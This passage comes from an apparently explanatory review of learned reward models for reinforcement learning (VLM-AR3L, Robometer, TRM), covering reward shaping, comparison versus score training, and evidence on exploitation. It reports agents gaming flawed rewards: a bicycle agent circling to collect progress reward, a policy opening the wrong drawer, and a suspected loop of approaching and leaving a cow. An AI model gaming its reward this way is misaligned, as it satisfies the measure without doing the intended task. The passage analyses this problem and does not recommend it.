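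They proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is best, and that any other form changes it in at least some environments. The best policy is therefore still the one that was best under the original reward, including any flaws in that reward. In VLM-AR3L the original reward would be the state reward, and if it favours bright pictures, the best policy would still favour them.

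Rewarding progress has led agents into loops before. Ng, Harada and Russell describe a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for getting closer to a goal but not penalized for moving away. It learned to ride in circles near the start.

Chen and colleagues tested a reward close to the safe form, using the difference between the state rewards of the current and earlier images as the transition reward. Policies trained on it did worse than those trained on F. They attribute this to errors in the state reward, which make the differences noisy. The difference would also be useless in RingWorld, because every complete lap would earn 0. Any reward that gives the agent a positive total for each lap has to break the condition, so a designer who wants one must know that the task is a cycle.

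### What the combinations leave untested

Robometer and TRM both use scored data to set the scale and comparisons to improve the ranking. Their results show that adding comparisons can improve a model trained on scores. Neither paper tests whether adding scores improves a model trained only on comparisons. Every reported version of Robometer keeps the progress loss, and TRM starts its pairwise training from a model that can already score. Of the loss weights tested for Robometer, equal weights worked best.

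Robometer's preferences also come from more reliable sources than most VLM comparisons in robot training, because most of its pairs have known answers. A general-purpose VLM comparing two images of a drawer has no known answer to work from. So Robometer's results are better evidence about the value of comparisons as training data than about whether to trust a VLM's choices.

The best evidence on exploitation comes from Robometer, and it is mixed. Robometer reported no false successes on the bowl task, but its rewards made the policy trained by Luo and colleagues open the wrong drawer more often, even though Robometer had been trained on many pairs in which one robot did the wrong task. Two drawers in one cabinet look much more alike than a bowl and the other objects in a dish rack, so the absence of false successes in one scene is weak evidence that there will be none in another.

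Generators trained with TRM improved on tests that TRM did not score, which makes severe exploitation of the reward unlikely. For image generation, though, those tests mostly check whether the picture follows the prompt, and they could fail to detect a drift towards dark or oversaturated images.

VLM-AR3L's success rates don't answer this question either. Its policies failed in about half of their attempts to hunt a cow. Comparing the learned reward in failed and successful attempts would show whether the agent was earning reward by repeatedly approaching the cow and drifting away.
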